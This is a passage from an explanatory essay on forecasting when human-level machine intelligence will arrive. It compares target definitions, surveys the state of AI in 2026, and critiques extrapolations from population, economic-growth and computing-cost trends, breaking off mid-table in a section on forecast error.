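# Forecasting Human-Level Machine Intelligence over a Century: Trend Extrapolation, Structural Arguments and the Probability of Arrival

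## What is being forecast, and the kinds of evidence

Human-level machine intelligence is a general term for artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, from writing software and drafting contracts to running experiments and managing a firm. People have tried to predict when it will arrive for most of the field's history. The earliest expert survey that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) found, in a study of AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, dates from 1973. Governments, investors and laboratories now plan around such estimates, which disagree by decades. Asking whether the machines will probably arrive within about a hundred years, meaning with a chance above one half, is less ambitious than asking for an exact date.

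The evidence is indirect because nothing like the arrival of human-level machine intelligence has happened before. Some forecasters fit curves to economic history or to the growth of computing power. Others reason from what is known about the brain, count how often past research programmes succeeded, poll specialists, or check how accurate earlier predictions were. To interpret this evidence, readers need to know what form a forecast takes and exactly what the forecaster was predicting.

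### A probability spread over dates

A serious forecast of human-level machine intelligence is a probability distribution over arrival dates. For each future year, it gives the probability that the technology will have arrived by then. The curve of these probabilities starts low and can only rise or stay level, because an arrival cannot be undone. It need not reach 100%, and any gap remaining at the far end is the probability that the technology never arrives.

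People usually quote one or two points on the curve. The median year is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The probability by 2100 is the height of the curve in that year. Both depend on what statisticians call the hazard, which is the probability that the machines arrive in a given year if they have not arrived before it.

Suppose the chance of arrival is always 1% a year. The chance of getting through *n* years without an arrival is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability of arrival within *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, that comes to 52%, so even a yearly chance as low as 1% makes arrival by 2100 slightly more likely than not. The probability passes 50% after 69 years, which makes 2095 the median year. A constant yearly chance is a simplification. Ten years at 7% followed by no chance at all would also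 bring the total just past 50%, and someone who expects a burst of progress and then a stall might hold roughly that view.

Forecasters rarely give a probability for every year. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, polled 2,778 AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Each person who forecast when AI would reach human-level performance gave three estimates. Half named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for three fixed years. The group then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so this method can't represent the view that human-level performance may never arrive.

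### The competing targets

The most demanding definitions in common use come from the same series of surveys. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents set aside tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and judged only whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. Other respondents estimated when the full automation of labour would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

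The researchers' median year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, even though machines that beat people at every task ought to beat them at every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. They suggest that people may think of physical work when they picture an occupation but not when they picture a task, or that some respondents took full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, despite the explicit instruction. The second suggestion seems quite plausible, because professional analysts have made the same mistake. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, describe the full-automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers about tasks with those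 about occupations.

Other researchers have used the same label for easier targets. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI to mean a system that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, required machines collectively to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019, and set no limit on cost. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters gave HLMI a median year of 2030, but the term there meant AI that beats people at every *cognitive* task. Part of the 17-year gap between that date and the AI researchers' 2047 arises because this definition leaves out physical tasks, such as those in plumbing and surgery.

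Muehlhauser tried to make the choices explicit by defining HLMI as a machine that can match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human cost. At that limit, replacing someone paid $50 an hour could cost $500,000 an hour. Such a high limit makes sense if the worry is what a government could do with such a machine, but it is nearly useless for predicting unemployment. For that purpose, Muehlhauser suggests limiting the cost to that of a human worker and requiring a lower share of occupations.

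The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The event panellists forecast is more than half of them agreeing that such a system exists. A footnote in the same publication describes AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so panellists who went by that wording would have had a higher standard of skill in mind.

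Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues trace it to Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a measurable threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

| Target | What the machines must achieve | Physical work | Cost | Use in the world |
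|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Beat human workers at every task | Included by the wording | Cheaper than people | Not required |
| Full automation of labour | Beat human workers in every occupation | Included | Cheaper than people | Not required |
| LEAP's AGI | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Excluded | Up to five times human labour | Commercially available |
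| Transformative AI | Change society as much as the industrial revolution did | Counts only if the change depends on it | No limit | Required |

LEAP's AGI is easier than HLMI on nearly every count. Transformative AI can't be placed on the same scale of difficulty. Machines that automated scientific research might transform the economy while people still did the wiring, and capable machines might go underused for years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it begins to cause measurable social change. They note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. They doubt that AI will take that long, because software spreads quickly. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months.

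### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest systems now outdo experts at some intellectual work and fall short of an ordinary employee at other work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). That month OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a stronger internal model generated the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But OpenAI also reported that it scored only 41.4% on another benchmark, AutomationBench. Reliability is a large part of the problem. According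 to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese trade-press analysis, the length of work Astra can handle alone drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Judgement is another part. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's newest model to rebuild a notoriously hard 1941 literature course as a website. It did what he thought would have taken people months, with no major factual errors, but its first version was joyless and the model did not detect this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two strongest, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

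In 2010 it mattered little which definition a forecaster used, because AI was far from meeting any of the definitions. Muehlhauser noted that even in 2016 the most general AI system could not beat every game for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Now the definition can determine whether the event has already happened. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition. Mollick, who counts only intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, judged in November that Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. HLMI as the surveys define it also includes the work of electricians and surgeons, and Mollick's tests provide no evidence about that work.

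Muehlhauser had argued that by the time a machine matches people at the last occupation on a list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others. So the time between reaching the easiest target and reaching the hardest, which was once trivial compared with the general uncertainty, may now be most of what is left to forecast.

### Deadlines and conditions

"By 2100" and "within a century" are now different deadlines. In December 2026, the year 2100 is 74 years away, while a full century runs to 2126, about a third longer. At a constant yearly chance of 1%, the extra 26 years raise the probability of arrival from 52% to 63%. For the full automation of labour, the surveyed researchers' median year is 2116, which puts their probability below one half by 2100 and above one half by 2126.

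Many forecasts are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when forecasting HLMI, but not when forecasting full automation. The HLMI forecasts therefore leave out cases in which a great war or a collapse of society stops research, which an unconditional forecast has to include. To convert a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster weights the cases with and without a disruption by their probabilities. Suppose the chance of arrival by 2100 is 80% if science goes on undisturbed, the chance of a major disruption is 15%, and the chance of arrival after a disruption is 40%. The unconditional probability is then 0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 40%, or 74%. A six-point correction matters little to a forecaster who starts at 80%, but a good deal to one who starts at 53%, because it takes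 the forecast below 50%.

It is not entirely clear what counts as a disruption. Muehlhauser's list includes societal collapse, an end to the long fall in the price of computing, and a decision not to proceed because of safety worries. It also includes events that would make the date earlier, such as a discovery of the algorithms behind human intelligence. A treaty that halted AI development while the rest of science continued might or might not violate the survey's assumption. Sarma and colleagues make a stricter assumption, that the present course of investment and improvement largely persists. An ordinary loss of funding could violate it.

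LEAP's median year also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance of that and, if it happens, a 50% chance that AGI comes by 2050. Multiplying the two gives an unconditional chance of only about 40% by 2050, and the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. The arithmetic is rough, since it combines medians from many people, but quoting 2050 as the year of even odds without the condition overstates the panel's forecast.

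### The vocabulary of evidence

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and assuming the curve will continue. The measurements might be world output, computing power per dollar, or the length of tasks that AI can complete. The method doesn't require a theory of why the curve has its shape, so it can't be used to predict when whatever drove the curve will run out.

A structural argument derives a forecast from a claim about what causes or limits the outcome. For example, if a brain performs a certain amount of computation, a machine that performs as much might be able to do what a brain does. Such an argument can apply beyond the range of past data, but it is no more reliable than the causal claim it depends on.

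Many forecasts combine structural arguments with trend extrapolation. According to Muehlhauser, the most common way in 2016 to extrapolate to HLMI was to estimate how much computation the brain does, then extend the trend in computing prices until that much became affordable. The brain estimate is the structural part, and the price projection is the trend extrapolation. He put very little weight on the result, partly because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude.

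A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to predict from. For human-level AI, it might be ambitious research programmes, technologies that remade the economy, or earlier predictions about AI itself. Past evidence does not establish which class is right, and different classes can give very different odds.

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from the record of similar cases, and the inside view when they predict from the details of the case at hand. A builder pricing a kitchen could use the outside view by looking up what the last twenty kitchens cost, or the inside view by listing every job. Forecasters disagree about how far to trust each view for AI, and even about which one a trend line belongs to.

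Expert opinion is harder to classify, because each expert has already combined trends, arguments and hunches in private. Agreement between methods is therefore difficult to interpret. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them. Muehlhauser was warier when he saw surveys and hardware trends agree in 2016, because the best-known hardware extrapolations had circulated for years and he suspected that the experts had absorbed them. His caution still seems right, since survey respondents, market traders and modellers all watch the same AI model releases.

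## Curves fitted to population and economic history

The growth of human population and output has tended to speed up over the past ten thousand years. Several researchers have fitted curves to that record and extended them forward, and many of the curves rise sharply at some point in the twenty-first century. Since the late 1990s, the most commonly proposed cause of such an abrupt change has been machines that can do people's work. The curves have therefore become a source of AI forecasts, although none of the data behind them concern AI.

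### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a short article in the journal *Science*, worked from 24 estimates of world population reaching back to the time of Christ. All three belonged to the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed the opposite for people. People communicate, so they can form coalitions, until humanity in effect plays as a single team against nature and every new member strengthens the team. The growth rate therefore rises with the population *N*:

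growth rate of *N* = *a* × *N*^(1/*k*)

When *k* is close to 1, doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate. The solution of this equation is a hyperbola, and the best fit to the 24 estimates was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero in mid-November 2026, and the population becomes infinite. Exponential growth never does this, because each doubling takes the same time as the one before. On the hyperbola each doubling uses up about half of the time that remains. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after it 17 and the one after that 8. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years.

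The formula is easy to check against rounded United Nations estimates of the real population.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.2 billion | 11% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | More than three times too high |

The formula gives a population of 179 billion for late 2025, a year before its predicted end date. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the real figure at about 8.3 billion.

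The paper's stated error on the date was 5.5 years either way, which gives a range from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The choice of Friday the 13th was a joke. The date was also von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. In another of the paper's jokes, the formula is run backwards and puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. The paper also jokingly proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, and expresses regret that people sent into space to relieve the crowding could not get a permit to return.

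Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They added that they themselves had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation. That figure is correct in years, but it is misleading because nearly all of the population growth on their fitted curve lies beyond the data. The curve passes through fewer than five doublings of population between the time of Christ and 1958, and an unlimited number between 1958 and doomsday.

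### How the trend lost its cause

Demographers disliked the paper. One objection was that a population can't double in less time than a pregnancy takes. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would prove unreliable in record time, according to the *Science* news story excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). Dorn was wrong. In 1994, halfway to the date, the real population was slightly ahead of the formula, as Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*.

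Yet the formula had stopped describing population growth long before. A larger population grows faster only if more people produce more knowledge and wealth, and more wealth leads to more surviving children. The second condition stopped holding because countries that grow richer go through the demographic transition, in which death rates fall first and birth rates fall later. Population surges between the two declines, and much of the world was at that stage in 1960. Then people began to choose smaller families. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

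The growth rate shows the break much earlier than the total population does. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, dates the peak growth rate to 1968, when world population grew by 2.1%, and says the rate has since halved. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, or 1.7% for 1968, 2.7% for 1990 and 3.7% for 2000. In the late 1960s, then, population was growing faster than the formula predicted, and the extra people hid the later slowdown in the totals for about 25 years. Someone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have thought the formula was doing very well, two decades after growth had stopped accelerating.

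Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family, and they expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Their forecast failed because the world has since come close to that rate, without a global control mechanism.

Retrospectives published around the predicted date disagreed about the lesson. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted by Slashdot, called the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha had discussed it with von Foerster and recalls his point as being that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves. The closing pages of von Foerster's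 paper support Rocha's account of what he intended, and its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as before. But Birchenall's warning applies whatever the intention, because the equation was fitted to data that ended during the unusual surge of the mid-twentieth century, and extrapolating from it meant assuming that the surge was part of a permanent law.

### Hanson's growth modes

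Population was a fair proxy for human capability while most people lived near subsistence. Income per head began to rise after about 1800, so researchers turned to world output instead. In June 1998 the economist Robin Hanson published two forecasts of when growth in world output would jump, with dates about a century apart.

The later date comes from *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), which treats growth as a market for investment capital. Let *σ* be the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the share of the gains that investors keep. Let *p* be the rate at which people discount the future and *n* the growth rate of population. With Hanson's standard assumption about attitudes to risk, the growth rate of consumption per person works out as

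*g* = (*σp* − *n*) / (1 − *σ*)

Hanson's values for 1995 were 68% for *σ*, 3% for *p* and 1.4% for *n*, which give growth of 2% a year. Raising *σ* to 95% increases growth to 29% a year, because the denominator is then close to zero. Hanson estimated that *σ* had risen from 34% in 1825 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. A straight line through those values reaches 100% around 2150. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that the line rested on three data points, and Hanson did not dispute it. The three values are also not direct measurements, since Hanson inferred each one from growth rates using the same model.

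The essay's reasoning about technology is more useful than the date it predicts. Hanson doubted that any single invention could raise growth quickly, because scarce inputs limit the gains from cheap ones. For example, the price of computers was falling fast, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and a particular trade was not.

The earlier date appeared in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an announcement in which Hanson suggested that a faster phase might begin within about 50 years. The full argument is in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he drafted in 1998 and revised in 2000. It uses 54 estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who had converted population figures into output. Hanson proposed that the economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a long time, until a new and faster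 way of growing becomes large enough to take over. He called these phases growth modes. To join an old mode with output *x* to a new one with output *y*, he used the formula

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up, and when it is close to 0, the changeover is very gradual. In the fit, the change from hunting to farming was sharp and the change from farming to industry was slow. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison, though he admitted that brain size is not output.

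| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | About 16, of brain size |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 |

The modes had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which also had the drawback of reaching infinity in 2004. The comparison makes the modes look better than they should, because they have eight adjustable parameters, far more than a hyperbola needs.

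Hanson dated the next mode by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry had already produced more doublings than hunting or farming, so by that rule the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of brain size moves the date to 2072. Counting only the doublings of a mode's own contribution while it dominates gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. An alternative version of the model, which adds four exponentials, gives dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson estimated the next mode's speed from the number of times the doubling time had halved at each transition, which was 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2. Applying these figures to a doubling time of 6.3 years gives an economy that doubles every one to three weeks.

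Hanson called that estimate remarkably precise, but a standard result in statistics shows that it is not. If *n* past values and the next one all come from the same continuous distribution, the chance that the next one lies between the smallest and largest so far is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). That is one half with three transitions, and one third with the two that remain if we leave out the brains. Even these figures assume that there will be another transition and that it will resemble the earlier ones. Hanson was more cautious in the abstract of a later version, which says that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

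Hanson also tested the method by fitting it to data that ended in 1900. The version with four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, because it placed the industrial changeover around 2060. He concluded that the method is worse at timing than at growth rates, which limits its use for forecasting an arrival date. Later data provide another test. In the preferred version, the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020, so growth in that year should be the average of their two rates, about 5.5%. Roodman's figures show output doubling between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year.

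Machine intelligence is Hanson's guess at what could cause such a jump. His 2000 revision mentions forecasts that computers would replace most human labour once a desktop machine matched the brain's computing power, which the forecasters expected in the mid-2020s. Later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that machine intelligence at or above the human level "would do nicely" as the cause. The growth modes would look the same if the cause were something else. One reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that a jump "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most people who had heard it would be dead by 2130.

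### A causal model and a random path

Hanson's modes describe the past without explaining why the economy sped up. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* had offered an explanation in 1993, using population estimates that went back a million years. In his model, everyone has some chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. The model also assumes a world near subsistence, where better technology soon leads to more people instead of higher incomes, so population depends on the level of technology. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population. This is almost exactly von Foerster's equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power 1/*k*, fitted at about 1.01.

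Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people saw faster technological change. This supports his model with evidence beyond the shape of the curve. The model is a structural argument, and its advantage is that it shows where the trend could break, namely at the link between technology and population, which the demographic transition broke.

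Roodman, who was working for Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether output had kept accelerating after population stopped. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people living on $400 a year produced $1.6 billion, to 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion. In the discussion of a later critique he gives his growth equation as roughly

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, growth is proportional to size, as Kremer found for population. Any value above 0 makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date, and Roodman's estimate was about 0.55.

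In Roodman's model, a random shock hits growth at every moment and changes everything that follows, so a plague or a lucky invention can move the take-off by centuries. Most earlier fits treat history as a smooth curve and the differences between the curve and the data as unexplained noise. Roodman ran the model 10,000 times from the Stone Age starting point. The median year in which output became infinite was 1527, though in one set of 20 runs it happened before 3000 BCE in one case and after 5000 CE in others. Starting from 2019, the median was 2047, and the 95% confidence range for that median was 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

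That last number is a probability about the real world only if the equation is right, and Roodman's own checks suggest it isn't. He fitted the model to data up to a given year, projected it to the next data point and recorded where the actual figure fell in the range of simulated outcomes. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly, but output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile, and the four values since 1990 were all low. Growth rose more suddenly in the industrial revolution than the equation predicts, and recent growth has been slower than it predicts. The smooth version of the curve requires growth of nearly 9% a year by the end of 2026, while world output has lately been growing at about 3%.

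Roodman took the theory behind the curve more seriously than the date. Standard growth models in the tradition of the economist Robert Solow avoid infinite output by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman let the economy invest in technology as well. In his example it starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation all four inputs double. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment also quadruples, so it then adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth speeds up because output is reinvested in every input, including technology.

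He does not believe that output will become infinite. The time new inventions take to spread is enough to rule that out, and when he added natural resources that the economy could exhaust, the explosion turned into a collapse. He reads the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could rise or fall sharply. If the long-run pattern continues, he considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion. He says he doesn't know whether most technological progress lies ahead or behind.

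### Disputed data and rival readings

The evidence for a smooth acceleration is weaker than Roodman's graphs suggest. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) asked whether growth had sped up throughout history or had stayed slow for a long time and then become fast. In the discussion under his post, he reports fitting an equation like Roodman's to population data ending in 1700. The exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the pre-industrial data are compatible with plain exponential growth, and most of the evidence for acceleration comes from the last three centuries.

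Garfinkel did not put much weight on that result either, because the data are poor. For most of the world, he says, population figures even for 1500 to 1800 are guesses. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. If modern counts were that uncertain, we can learn very little from the exact shape of a curve through 5000 BCE.

He preferred an explanation in which the industrial revolution was a change of state with its own causes. One such account, by the economic historian Robert Allen, starts with expanding trade, which raised wages in England. High wages made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, which were profitable to run because coal was cheap. American crops such as maize and potatoes also raised Old World populations after 1500, a stroke of luck that could happen only once. If that is roughly what happened, the past speed-up had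 little to do with a general law linking size to growth, so there is no such law to extrapolate.

Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's case counted against an exponent of exactly 1, but that any exponent above zero leads to a singularity. He conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all over. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the idea of an older acceleration. If population grew fivefold between the time of Christ and 1700, he calculated, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth in the ten thousand years before. He argued that no plausible error in the data is that large, so growth must have been slower in the distant past. Garfinkel answered that one unusually fast stretch might still be noise.

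Christiano seems to have the better of that exchange, but it settles less than it might appear to, because measuring history in doublings of output instead of years, as he wanted to, gives recent decades a lot of weight. A reader of *Hyperbolic growth* objected that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. Hanson's entire farming era contained only 7.6 doublings. These data can support about as much as Christiano himself took from historical extrapolation, which he summed up as "maybe, maybe not".

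Some economists fit the modern record with curves that don't accelerate. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. He found that it rises by roughly equal steps, so its percentage growth gradually declines. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, found strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, even starting from a low prior probability that it was right. Additive growth is a better guide to the next decade than a hyperbola. A later jump is still possible, though, because Philippon's account of the distant past includes breaks at which the size of the steps changed.

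### Machine labour and the broken feedback

Supporters of the growth argument reply that the doomsday equation failed because richer people stopped having more children, whereas a company or a government with more money can always buy more machines. Machines that could do the work of researchers would restore the feedback in which extra output produces extra inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, an essay on von Foerster's equation, suggests that AI could revive this feedback by converting money into researchers. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, makes the case with formal models. Davidson accepts that income per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up. But he argues that if AI could substitute for workers, standard models would typically predict explosive growth, which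 he defines as more than 30% a year.

FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small change in the assumed returns to capital can overturn such results. Let output be proportional to *K*^*α*, where *K* is the stock of capital, including the machines that replace workers. If the economy reinvests a fixed share of output, capital's percentage growth rate is proportional to *K*^(*α* − 1). Growth therefore accelerates to infinity if *α* is above 1, but slows because of diminishing returns if *α* is even slightly below 1.

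The objection rules out a singularity, but it is a weaker argument against a boom. If *α* is 0.95, a thousandfold increase in capital reduces the growth rate by less than a third, and such an economy would still transform the world. Bottlenecks like those Hanson described in 1998 are a more serious problem. If some essential work still needs people, each added machine raises output by less, and the feedback weakens long before diminishing returns to capital in general become a problem.

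In any case, the reply explains how human-level AI might cause rapid growth once it exists, so it is not evidence that human-level AI will arrive. To get a probability of arrival from the historical curves, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a jump in growth is and how likely AI would be to cause it. If those probabilities were 30% and 80% for the next century, the chance of a jump caused by AI would be 24%. The forecaster would then have to add the chance that the machines arrive without such a jump, perhaps because employers adopt them slowly or governments restrict them. The curves therefore bear more directly on transformative AI, whose definition includes its effects on society, than on HLMI, which requires only that the machines be feasible.

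Curves fitted to population or world output also leave out everything specific to AI, including how much computation a mind needs, what that computation costs and whether anyone knows how to program one. Hanson's growth modes, for example, would have given the same dates in 2000 even if all AI research had stopped in 1999.

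## Trends in computing power and AI performance

Forecasters can extrapolate from two kinds of measurement of the machines themselves. Engineers have tracked the cost and performance of computers for decades, and researchers now score successive AI systems on common scales. These trends are far steeper than any in the economic record, but the AI trends cover only a few years. How much to trust them depends partly on how well similar trends have predicted other technologies.

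### Moore's law and its rivals

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, published a paper showing that the number of transistors on a microchip was rising exponentially. Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, named the pattern Moore's law, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). In the best-known version, the number doubles every two years. Researchers also use the name more loosely for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year.

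Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the looser version against five other proposed laws. They gathered yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and computer memory, with records of 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted each law only to data from before some past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. This method, called hindcasting, is a much harder test than fitting a curve to a complete record. One law with extra parameters fitted the past well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

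The best forecasts came from a law that Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Moore's law was only slightly worse. The two perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too, so total past production doubles at regular intervals. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

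Whether progress depends on time or on accumulated effort matters more for AI than these results suggest. If it depends on time alone, it will continue whatever companies spend. If it depends on accumulated effort, it will slow down when spending on chips and research stops growing exponentially, which must happen before that spending exceeds the whole economy. Production rarely fell in the data that Nagy and colleagues used, so their tests provide little evidence about what happens to a trend once its funding levels off.

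### The error of a forecast to 2100

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how the likely error of such a forecast grows with its length. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + noise

Here *μ* is the average yearly change and *K* is the standard deviation of the noise. A lucky or unlucky year shifts the whole future path, because nothing later pulls the cost back to the old line. A forecaster estimates *μ* from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it *t* years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is then

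*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The *t* inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which add *K*² of variance each year. The *t*²/*m* comes from estimating the slope as an average of *m* noisy changes, which has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Extending the slope for *t* years multiplies its error by *t* and its variance by *t*².

Farmer and Lafond compared the forecast errors predicted by their model with the actual errors in 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Most of the hindcasts were fitted on very short records, and none reached more than 20 years ahead. Once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, the actual errors grew about as fast as the model predicted.

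The formula can be extended to 2100, 74 years away. For example, Farmer and Lafond estimated that the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year (a fall of 0.50 in its logarithm), with a *K* of 0.24.

| Length of record | *t* + *t*²/*m* | Standard error in 2100 | Error in transistor cost | Same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 74 + 782 = 856 | 29*K* | 1,100-fold | 14 |
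| 70 years | 74 + 78 = 152 | 12*K* | 19-fold | 6 |

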